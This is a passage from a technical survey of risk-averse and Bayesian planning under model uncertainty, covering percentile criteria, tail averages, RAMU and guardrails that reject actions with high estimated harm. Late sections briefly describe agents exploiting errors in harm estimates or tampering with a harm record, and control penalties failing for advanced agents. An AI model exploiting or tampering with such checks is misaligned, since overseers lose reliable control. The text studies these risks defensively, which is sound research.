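Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, proposed percentile criteria as a compromise between optimistic and pessimistic planning. They found some versions efficiently solvable and others "highly intractable". Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, state the problem for the total reward $V_m(\pi)$ as

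$$\max_{\pi}\ \max_{y}\ y\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{m:\,V_m(\pi)\ge y} b(m)\ge 1-\delta.$$

Here the share is fixed, and the planner looks for the highest level $y$ it can guarantee at that share. Setting $\delta=0$ maximises the worst case, and $\delta=0.5$ maximises the median. If $y$ is too low, the people responsible can collect more data or try another method before deploying the policy.

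Behzadian and colleagues credit Delage and Mannor with showing that the problem is NP-hard. The difficulty is visible even with a short list of models, because the planner has to choose which ones to ignore. With 100 equally likely models and a share of 90%, it may ignore any ten, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose them.

A tail average avoids this choice. For any threshold $c$, it satisfies

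$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi)\;\le\;c+\frac1\alpha\sum_m b(m)\max\big(0,\;h_m(\pi)-c\big),$$

and the two sides are equal for the right $c$. The inequality follows from the dual form, since no harm exceeds $c$ by more than the term in the sum and no weight grows by more than $1/\alpha$. For Fast and the worst quarter, $c=0.01$ gives $0.01+4\times0.1\times0.39=0.166$. In the linear program over belief states, the planner can treat $c$ and each model's excess over it as unknowns, so that all the constraints stay linear.

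The usual way to approximate a percentile is to solve a robust MDP whose plausible set contains the true model with probability at least $1-\delta$. The worst-case result over that set is then a valid percentile guarantee, and the robust Bellman recursion can compute it if the set is rectangular.

This approximation is often too cautious. Behzadian and colleagues build a separate region for each state and action and divide $\delta$ equally among them, so the chance that any region excludes the true transition probabilities is at most $\delta$. In their machine-replacement problem, with 10 states, 2 actions and $\delta=0.05$, each region must contain 99.75% of the belief about its transitions. The recursion then assumes the worst distribution in every region at once.

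For example, suppose a route has ten stretches, and the beliefs about their costs are independent normal distributions, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. The total exceeds 11.0 with probability 5%. A robust planner that divides the 5% equally among the stretches allows 1.52 for each, or 15.2 in total. With a budget of 12, it would reject the route, although the route comfortably meets the percentile constraint.

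Behzadian and colleagues reduce the loss by changing the shape of the regions. They show that the gap between the robust guarantee and the best percentile guarantee is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest span of a region, where the span is how much the expected value of the next state can vary within the region. Shifting probability between two equally good states does not change this expected value, so a region can be wide in that direction and narrow in the directions that do change it.

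In one example, an action leads to three possible outcomes with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The belief about their probabilities is a Dirichlet distribution with counts of 10, 10 and 1, and the guarantee must hold with 80% probability under this belief. A standard region guarantees a return of only −0.06, while a reshaped region of about the same volume guarantees 0.16. The exact 20th percentile of the return, which depends only on the probability of the bad outcome, is about 0.15. A valid guarantee can't exceed this, so the reshaped region is close to the best possible here, and the reported 0.16 presumably contains a small sampling or rounding error.

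The improvement varied across five test problems. Behzadian and colleagues measured how far each guarantee fell below the best return in the average model, as a fraction of that return's size. These are the results for $\delta=0.05$ with regions that limit a sum of absolute differences:

| Problem | Shortfall, standard regions | Shortfall, reshaped regions |
|---|---|---|
| River swimming | 0.60 | 0.25 |
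| Machine replacement | 1.56 | 0.41 |
| Population control | 5.24 | 1.84 |
| Inventory | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Pole on a cart | 0.77 | 0.12 |

The typical shortfall fell by a factor of 2.8. Part of the remaining shortfall may be unavoidable, because perhaps no policy can guarantee the return that the average model predicts. When the method had to give guarantees without a prior, the typical shortfall fell by a factor of only 1.6. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later showed that even these reshaped regions can be suboptimal for the percentile problem.

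### Risk over models and risk over outcomes

All the calculations so far average over chance within each model before accounting for the spread between models. A planner can also apply a tail average to the outcomes of individual runs, so that the average reflects both bad luck and bad models.

*Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019) defines both versions with a utility function, which converts a return into a measure of how desirable it is. One version averages the utility of every run's return, which covers both kinds of uncertainty. The other takes the utility of the expected return in each model and then averages over the belief, which covers only uncertainty about the model. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis consider the second version more relevant to applications such as self-driving cars, where they regard the system as nearly deterministic and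 most uncertainty as lack of information. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Meraklı and Küçükyavuz, 2019) also targets losses from not knowing the true parameters, and applies its method to disaster relief.

The two versions can give very different answers. Compare Fast with a machine known to fail in exactly 4.9% of runs:

| Average over the worst quarter | Fast | Known 4.9% failure rate |
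|---|---|---|
| Of the models | 0.166 | 0.049 |
| Of the runs | 0.196 | 0.196 |

For a single run that either fails or doesn't, the average over the worst runs depends only on the overall probability of failure. It is $0.049/0.25=0.196$ for both machines, so we can't use it to tell whether the danger comes from an unknown floor or from ordinary chance.

The difference reappears when the outcome is a total over many runs. If 100 robots use Fast, the worst tenth of cases averages about 9 failures when the robots are on separate floors and about 40 when they all share one floor. A tail average therefore reflects the correlation between accidents, as long as the planner applies it to the fleet's total and not to each robot.

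Eriksson and Dimitrakakis also define an epistemic tail average, which is a policy's average expected return over the fraction $\alpha$ of the belief where that return is lowest. They describe it as performance in the least likely models, but the tail excludes unlikely models in which the policy does well.

Their experiments give little evidence about the benefits. In a grid world, cautious and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically, with a small difference in the number of falls. In an option-pricing problem, they found that the policy based on the tail average and a policy with a nearly risk-neutral utility function were both overly cautious, while policies with much stronger risk aversion behaved like ordinary ones. Stronger risk aversion should produce more caution, so the differences may partly reflect how well each policy was trained.

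### Planning against a limited adversary

*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) plans over belief states to maximise the tail average of the total return. This covers both the risk from uncertainty about the model and the risk from chance within a run. The paper shows that nature may multiply a model's weight by one factor and the probabilities of the steps in a run by others, as long as the product of all these factors over the whole run is at most $1/\alpha$.

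In the floor example with $\alpha=0.25$, nature can raise the weight of the slippery floor from 0.10 to 0.21 and the probability of failure there from 0.40 to 0.76. These increases, by factors of about 2.1 and 1.9, multiply to about the permitted factor of four. With a similar change for dry floors, the overall probability of failure becomes 0.196, which is the average over the worst quarter of runs.

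Like the bounds in the previous section, a tail average fixed at the start doesn't satisfy Bellman's principle by itself. Rigter and colleagues add a number $y$ to the belief state to track how much nature can still change. It starts at $\alpha$, and nature may multiply the next probability by at most $1/y$:

$$V(s,b,y)=\max_a\Big\{R(s,a)+\min_{\xi}\sum_{s'}\xi(s')\,\bar P_b(s,a,s')\,V\big(s',b',y\,\xi(s')\big)\Big\}.$$

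Here $\bar P_b$ is the average transition probability under the current belief, $b'$ is the updated belief, and $\xi$ contains the factors by which nature multiplies the probabilities, chosen so that the new probabilities add up to 1. If $\alpha=0.25$ and nature doubles the probability of a step, $y$ rises to 0.5 and nature can double the probability of one more step in that run.

Solving the recursion exactly is even harder than ordinary planning over belief states, because nature has infinitely many options at each belief state. Rigter and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many runs and concentrates on the most promising branches. The search starts with a few options for nature and gradually adds others that it predicts will be harmful. It has to compute the belief at every node, which limits it to simple priors.

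They tested the method on two problems. In a betting game, the agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet up to 10 in each of six rounds. It doesn't know its probability of winning, which averages 10/11 under the prior. In a driving task, a car crosses a town with four types of road whose travel times are uncertain. It earns 80 for arriving, minus the time taken. The table gives the average return over the worst 3% and worst 20% of 2,000 runs. They set each risk-averse planner to optimise the average return over the worst fraction shown in the column.

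| Planner | Betting, 3% | Betting, 20% | Driving, 3% | Driving, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigter and colleagues' method | 9.98 | 20.09 | 23.51 | 27.76 |
| Value iteration over beliefs | 10.00 | 20.77 | Too slow | Too slow |
| Policy gradient over beliefs | 2.90 | 19.85 | 23.92 | 24.70 |
| Value iteration in the average model | 0.00 | 19.33 | 20.65 | 20.42 |
| Tree search for the average return | 0.00 | 17.07 | 5.56 | 21.46 |

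Rigter and colleagues claim that their method significantly outperforms the others, but it was the best in only one of the four columns and close to the best in the rest. It was more consistent than policy gradient, which adjusts a policy step by step and did very badly in one of the betting tests.

The zero for value iteration in the average model comes from the same kind of error as in the automatic door example. The planner was meant to protect the worst 3% of runs, but it still lost all its money in them. Rigter and colleagues explain that it underestimated the probability of losing repeatedly.

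The protection substantially reduced average returns. In the betting game, the planner that maximised the average return earned 59.36. Rigter and colleagues' method averaged 10.00 when it targeted the worst 3%, the same as an agent that never bets. In the driving task, targeting the worst 20% reduced the average return from 50.16 to 38.33.

Their search took 17.9 seconds per game for the 3% target, while value iteration over beliefs took 8,620 seconds once and could then reuse its policy. Value iteration would therefore take less total time after about 480 games. The tests drew each true model from the planner's own prior, so they don't show how the search performs when the belief is wrong.

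### Risk measures in safe reinforcement learning

Queeney and Benosman's method, RAMU, applies its risk measure to both the reward and a safety cost. It generates several alternative next states from each change of state observed in its single training environment by multiplying every component of the change by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. It then estimates the future cost from each alternative and gives the worst ones more weight.

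Their experiments use the Wang transform, a risk measure from insurance, instead of a tail average. With five alternatives and their chosen level of caution, the weights from worst to best are about 0.46, 0.23, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06. Applied once to Fast, the transform raises the weight of the slippery floor from 0.10 to 0.30 and gives a failure probability of 0.126. Unlike a tail average with a small fraction, it always gives the good models some weight.

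RAMU applies the risk measure again at every step. Queeney and Benosman prove that this is equivalent to taking the worst case over beliefs whose weights can change separately for each state and action. The equivalence depends on a rectangular belief, so the result can differ greatly from that of a risk measure over whole models. In the corridor where a hazard strikes either at every step or never, with belief 0.1 that it strikes, the Wang transform gives a probability of harm of 0.30 when applied over whole models and 0.97 when applied at each of ten steps.

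Stepwise caution can also correct a dangerous error. For the robot whose steering always pulls to the same unknown side, the average model predicts almost no risk of hitting a wall. The Wang transform gives the more harmful direction a weight of 0.77 at every step, which raises the predicted probability of a collision to at least 0.75, closer to the true probability of 1.

Queeney and Benosman tested RAMU in 2023 on five simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a two-legged and a four-legged robot each walk and run. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, and the policy could violate a safety limit in at most 100 of them on average. A violation occurred when the cart left its permitted range, the two-legged robot's joints moved too fast, or the four-legged robot's joints bent too far.

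After training, they changed one physical property of each machine. They varied the pole's length from 0.75 to 1.25 times normal, the two-legged robot's torso length from 0.10 to 0.50 (normally 0.30), and the four-legged robot's torso density from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal. They trained five policies per task and ran each ten times in every test environment.

One version of domain randomisation varied the property that would later change in the tests, over the middle half of the test range. The other varied a different property, such as the pole's mass or the friction of the ground. The adversarial method trained an opponent to raise costs and let it intervene with 5% probability. The table gives the share of policies within the budget across all tasks and test environments, and shows rewards and costs relative to ordinary safe reinforcement learning.

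| Method | Within budget | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU with the Wang transform | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| RAMU with a plain average | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Domain randomisation, property that changed | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomisation, other property | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Adversarial training | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

Most of RAMU's improvement came from considering altered transitions at all, which raised the share within the budget from 51% to 74% even with a plain average. The risk measure added another six percentage points. It had a clearer effect on costs, reducing them by about a quarter compared with the plain average.

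Domain randomisation was nearly as safe as RAMU and earned more reward when engineers knew which property would change. When they randomised the wrong property, it was barely better than ordinary safe learning. RAMU's general perturbations are therefore most useful when engineers know that the simulator is inaccurate but don't know where. Adversarial training was slightly safer than RAMU overall, but it requires harmful interference during training, which may be unacceptable on a real machine.

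RAMU still exceeded the budget in a fifth of cases. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the chosen distribution of perturbations. A longer torso or a heavier body may change the dynamics in ways that random factors between 0.8 and 1.2 don't reproduce. The same limitation may explain RAMU's poor result on the simulated race car in As and colleagues' later comparison with SPiDR.

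## The worst case among models the evidence still supports

Percentile constraints and tail averages use the belief to weigh results. A planner can also use the belief to rule out models that the evidence has made too improbable, then take the worst case over the rest. The constraint can therefore loosen as the robot learns.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea for a guardrail that rejects any action an agent proposes if its estimated probability of harm is too high. The paper begins with a committee whose members have different theories, all equally compatible with the data. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' predictions of harm, like taking a vote, can overrule the member who is right. If nine members predict harm with probability 0.01 and the tenth predicts 0.90, the average is 0.099,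 which falls below a limit of 0.10, and the guardrail allows the action. The highest prediction, by contrast, can't be lower than the correct one.

Theories differ in credibility, and if the worst case is taken over all of them, a single absurd theory could rule out every action. Bengio and colleagues therefore consider only theories that are still plausible given the data.

### Ranking the models and cutting the list

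The guardrail ranks the models by posterior, meaning their weight in the belief after the observations so far. If $m_1$ is the most probable model, $m_2$ the next, and so on, model $m_n$ stays in the candidate set when

$$b(m_n)\;\ge\;\alpha\sum_{k\le n}b(m_k).$$

Each model must hold at least a share $\alpha$ of the weight accumulated down to and including it. Once one model fails this test, all later ones fail too, because their weights are no larger and the running total never shrinks. In this invented case, $\alpha$ is 0.1:

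| Model | Posterior | Running total | Share of total | Predicted harm | Stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.01 | Yes |
| B | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.02 | Yes |
| C | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.105 | 0.30 | Yes |
| D | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.90 | No |

The action's average harm over the belief is 0.086. Its worst-case harm is 0.30 among the retained models and 0.90 among all models. With a limit of 0.10, the action passes only if the guardrail uses the average.

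The result depends heavily on $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.05$, model D re-enters the candidate set and the estimate rises to 0.90. At $\alpha=0.11$, model C drops out and the estimate falls to 0.02, well below the average. Taking the worst case over a candidate set can therefore be less cautious than averaging. At $\alpha=1$, the guardrail uses only the most probable model.

*Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (2022) avoids a sharp cut-off by shifting the belief towards models with bad results instead of deleting any. It proves that planning against its imagined adversary is equivalent to planning in an MDP whose transition probabilities are averages over the shifted belief. This simplifies computation, but it also means the method in effect redraws the model at every step.

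*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which concerns agents that act on stored information, requires an action to have both a low expected loss and a small probability of a loss above a threshold. If the loss is each model's predicted harm and the threshold is 0.10, the action in the table meets the first requirement, with an expected loss of 0.086. But models C and D, which together hold 15% of the belief, predict harm above the threshold, so the action fails the second requirement if the permitted probability is 10%. Like a percentile constraint, the second requirement doesn't limit how far a loss can exceed the threshold.

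### Why the true model rarely leaves the set

Suppose the true model $m^*$ is on the list and had weight $b_0(m^*)>0$ before any data. Bengio and colleagues prove that if

$$\alpha<\delta\,b_0(m^*),$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true model stays in the candidate set after every observation, however long the run. While it is in the set, the worst retained prediction is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The guarantee covers all times and all proposed actions together, so the guardrail can check as often as it likes without using up the error allowance $\delta$.

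The proof follows one number, the reciprocal of the true model's weight. By Bayes' rule, an observation $z$ changes it to

$$\frac{1}{b'(m^*)}=\frac{1}{b(m^*)}\cdot\frac{\sum_k b(k)\,P_k(z)}{P_{m^*}(z)}.$$

Since $m^*$ is true, $z$ occurs with probability $P_{m^*}(z)$. Averaging over the possible observations cancels the denominator, and what remains of the second factor sums to at most 1, so the reciprocal never rises on average. Bengio and colleagues compare it to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If such a price had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever rising twentyfold, buying the share and waiting for that rise would be profitable on average. So the true model's weight has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below a twentieth of its starting value. The theorem follows because the running total never exceeds 1, so any model with a weight of at least $\alpha$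 passes the test.

Suppose the robot can take repeated readings from the warning sensor described earlier, which is right 90% of the time on either floor, and that the readings are independent given the floor. The slippery floor has a prior probability of 0.1, so with an error allowance of 5%, $\alpha$ must be below 0.005. We use 0.004.

After one clear reading (no warning), the slippery-floor model stays in the set. When clear readings outnumber warnings by two, that model's weight falls to 0.0014 and it drops out. The robot may then drive fast, because the worst failure probability among the remaining models is 0.01 instead of 0.40. If the floor is actually slippery, the probability that clear readings ever get two ahead is $(1/9)^2$, or about 1.2%, which is within the 5% allowance. Under a worst-case constraint over a fixed set of models, the robot could never drive fast, however many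 clear readings it collected.

The drawback is that $\alpha$ must be tiny when the true model has a low prior probability, and this can make the candidate set large. With a prior of 0.01 on the true model and a 5% error allowance, $\alpha$ must be below 0.0005. If the most probable model has a weight of 0.6, the candidate set holds at most five models when $\alpha$ is 0.1 but may hold up to 1,022 when it is 0.0005.

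A sharper analysis can't remove this penalty in general. Suppose the true model assigns probability 0.05 to a particular first observation, the only other model assigns it probability 1, and both models predict fair coin tosses from then on. There is then a 5% chance that the first observation lowers the true model's weight from 0.01 to about 0.0005. The weight stays there, because no later observation can distinguish the models.

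When observations do distinguish the models, though, a small $\alpha$ requires little extra data, because the amount needed grows with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$. A typical sensor reading multiplies the odds in favour of the true floor by about 5.8, so lowering $\alpha$ by a factor of 100 takes only two or three more readings. The serious problem is models that predict harm but match the true model on everything the robot has seen.

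### Regions around an estimate

A finite ranking doesn't work when the transition probabilities can take any value. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) instead draws many samples from the posterior, averages them, and uses the smallest region around that average that holds the required share of the belief as the plausible set. *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2018) reports that such regions can give much tighter guarantees than sets that have to work for any distribution.

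For the manoeuvre with three falls in 100 attempts, the distribution-free set allowed a fall probability of 0.24. If the belief starts with a count of one for each of the five possible next states, then after the same data there is only about a 0.5% chance, under that belief, that the true probability exceeds 0.10. The earlier calculation allowed the same 0.5% chance of error for each state–action pair, because it divided a total of 5% equally among ten pairs.

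A region with 95% of the belief contains the true model 95% of the time, averaged over that belief, so it may miss an improbable true model every time. The other Bayesian guarantee, the theorem of Bengio and colleagues, holds for each possible true model separately, as long as $\alpha$ is small enough for that model's prior.

### What independent data would add

If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the posterior eventually concentrates on the true model, provided that this model had positive prior probability and no two models make identical predictions. The guardrail then doesn't need $\alpha$. Bengio and colleagues have it pick the model $\tilde m$ with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm, and use that model's prediction. For models A to D, the products are 0.006, 0.005, 0.030 and 0.045, so the guardrail picks D and rejects the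 action.

Once the true model has the highest posterior, the rule works because

$$b(m^*)\,h_{\tilde m}\;\ge\;b(\tilde m)\,h_{\tilde m}\;\ge\;b(m^*)\,h_{m^*}.$$

Dividing by $b(m^*)$ shows that the predicted harm is at least the true harm. But the theorem guarantees this only after a finite but unspecified number of observations, so an engineer can't tell whether the guarantee applies yet.

A robot's observations are rarely independent, because its earlier observations affect where it goes and what it sees next. Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound for this case that uses the same products, but it divides the largest one by $\delta\,b_0(m^*)$, a step the candidate set avoids. With the prior of 0.01 and the 5% allowance, the bound is $0.045/0.0005=90$, which is too large to limit a probability.

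### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, with unknown average rewards. There were ten arms and ten possible features. Each feature was randomly present or absent in each arm, and the agent could see which features each arm had. An arm's average reward was the number of its features that were on a hidden list, and each actual reward included normally distributed noise with a variance of 1. All 1,024 possible lists were equally likely at the start, and each reward gave the agent evidence about which list was correct.

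If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The threshold was about equal to the average reward that the best arm could be expected to have, so the most profitable arms were also the most dangerous. An episode lasted at most 25 steps and also ended if the guardrail rejected every arm. The experiment compared four kinds of guardrail over 10,000 episodes:

- the worst prediction in the candidate set, for various values of $\alpha$;
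- the prediction of the model with the largest product of posterior and harm;
- the average prediction over the posterior;
- the true probability of harm, which a real guardrail wouldn't know.

With a small $\alpha$, the candidate-set guardrail rejected almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely rejected an arm, and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values performed much like the posterior average, sometimes better on both reward and explosions and sometimes worse on both. The product rule was about as cautious as a small $\alpha$, although its assumption of independent data was false here.

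A rough calculation suggests why the small values of $\alpha$ did so badly. For a 95% guarantee, $\alpha$ must be below $0.05/1024$, or about 0.00005. With $\alpha$ that small, the candidate set at the first step contains all 1,024 lists, including the one in which every feature yields a reward. The threshold is about 4.1. Under that list, every arm with three or more features exceeds the harm limit of 0.1, which leaves no arm in about 57% of episodes. The posterior average permits arms with up to four features, which leaves at least one arm in about 99% of episodes.

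Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the candidate-set estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm. For large $\alpha$, this happened far more often than the theorem guarantees, but the high overall rate came from the safer arms. For arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, the estimate was usually too low. A guardrail can therefore avoid underestimating harm for most actions and still underestimate it for the more dangerous ones.

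Even the guardrail that used the true model allowed many explosions at a limit of 0.1, because 25 actions that each have a 0.1 probability of harm will cause at least one explosion with probability 0.93.

The same cut-off can have much smaller drawbacks when the agent can ask somebody questions. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) uses it for an agent that imitates a human demonstrator. The agent picks each action with the lowest probability that any retained model of the demonstrator assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks the demonstrator to choose.

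In their toy example, a simulated travel adviser recommends restaurants to three demanding clients, who leave if they notice that the recommendations don't follow their preferences. The agent considered 531,441 models of the adviser and used an $\alpha$ of $10^{-14}$. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, on roughly 4% of client requests, and no client left. Asking was safe and each answer taught the agent about the adviser, whereas in the bandit, rejecting every arm ended the episode.

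*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that averaging is risky in this setting too. Developers often train an agent with a penalty for departing from a trusted policy. The paper shows that this penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced agent if a Bayesian prediction of the policy replaces the policy itself. A simple case suggests why. Suppose a model with 1% of the belief predicts that the trusted person would take an action half the time, and every other model rules the action out. The average still gives the action a probability of 0.005, but the minimum over the retained models is zero as long as at least one of the others is in the set.

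### Events without a precedent

The candidate set builds on Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent adds models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds $\beta$. It then maximises its lowest expected reward across those models. For models A to D, $\beta=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.1$ keep the same three. The rules differ when many models are about equally likely. With 1,000 equally likely models, the $\beta$ rule keeps 901 and the $\alpha$ rule keeps ten.

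Cohen and Hutter want the agent to avoid causing disasters that nobody has described in advance. For any event $E$ that has not happened yet, they consider a model that matches the truth until $E$ occurs and then gives zero reward forever. No observation before $E$ can distinguish this model from the truth, so the ratio of their weights stays at its initial value $c_E$. While this model is in the set, any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses something else or, if every plan has a worst-case value of zero, hands the decision to a mentor, either a human or a policy already known to be safe.

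The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause $E$ is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,b_0(m^*)}.$$

If the true model has a prior of 0.01 and the imagined one is a thousand times less likely, limiting this probability to 5% requires a $\beta$ of 0.9999995. The theorem also requires models rich enough to detect $E$. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero, but both results hold only in the limit. The agent is tractable, they say, only for very simple classes of models.

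Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, obtain similar protection from an ordinary average. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's belief includes models in which the reward can fall to $-L$. If the agent assigns probability $p$ to a permanent reward of $-L$, its predicted value is at most

$$(1-p)-pL=1-(L+1)p.$$

A mentor takes over whenever this value is $-1$ or lower. With $L=999$, this happens once $p$ reaches 0.002. Using an expected value can therefore produce extreme caution if the imagined loss is large enough, as in the earlier example of the stairwell fall.

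For any event that a computer program can detect from the history, a sufficiently large $L$ ensures that the agent never causes it before a mentor does. Each extra bit in the shortest such program doubles the $L$ that the theorem requires. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's bound, this requirement doesn't depend on the prior weight of the true environment. A larger $L$ can still lead to many more safety handovers, because the proven limit on their expected number is proportional to $L$. With $L=999$, a discount factor of 0.99 and a prior weight of 0.01 on the true environment, that limit is about 460,000.

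Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that no computer can run the agent exactly and that the agent can't tell good novelty from bad. The agent may never achieve a beneficial result that is beyond every mentor. The protection also depends on the mentors, since the agent may repeat a disaster that a mentor has caused.

### What the candidate set requires

The theorem doesn't apply if the true model has no prior weight. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin when the prior includes only two models, a coin biased towards heads and one with the opposite bias. The belief swings forever between near certainty in each.

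Whoever chooses $\alpha$ also doesn't know which model is true, and so doesn't know the true model's prior. In a very broad class of models, that prior can be extremely small. If the prior halves with every bit needed to describe a model, a true model that takes 30 bits to describe has a prior of about one in a billion, and a 5% allowance requires an $\alpha$ below about one in 21 billion.

Computing the posterior is easy for 1,024 lists but not for realistic theories of the world. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate the posterior and to search for cautious theories. They expect the candidate set to be much harder to approximate than the posterior alone, and they warn that an agent might learn to exploit errors in the estimate of harm. The theorem assumes exact posteriors, so it does not bound the size of those errors.

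*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later proposal that returns to averaging over models. Its guardrail uses a trained predictor to estimate the posterior probability of harm, and blocks an output if the estimated odds of harm are too high compared with those of giving no answer. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way. But they define safety relative to the posterior, which can itself be wrong if the data are insufficient or the prior is bad. Even a perfect predictor of the posterior could therefore allow a harmful output, because the model that correctly predicts the harm can be outweighed by the others.

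Excessive caution remains an open problem. Some simple theories may classify harmless actions as harmful without ever conflicting with the data, so they stay in the candidate set however much data is collected. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour, which would give the guardrail evidence against these theories.

The same persistence can be useful, as their example of a faulty record of harm shows. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the system records harm. While the recording works, both fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their weights doesn't change. A small enough $\alpha$ very probably keeps both in the set. If the first theory treats tampering with the record as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper, even though no past data show what tampering would do.
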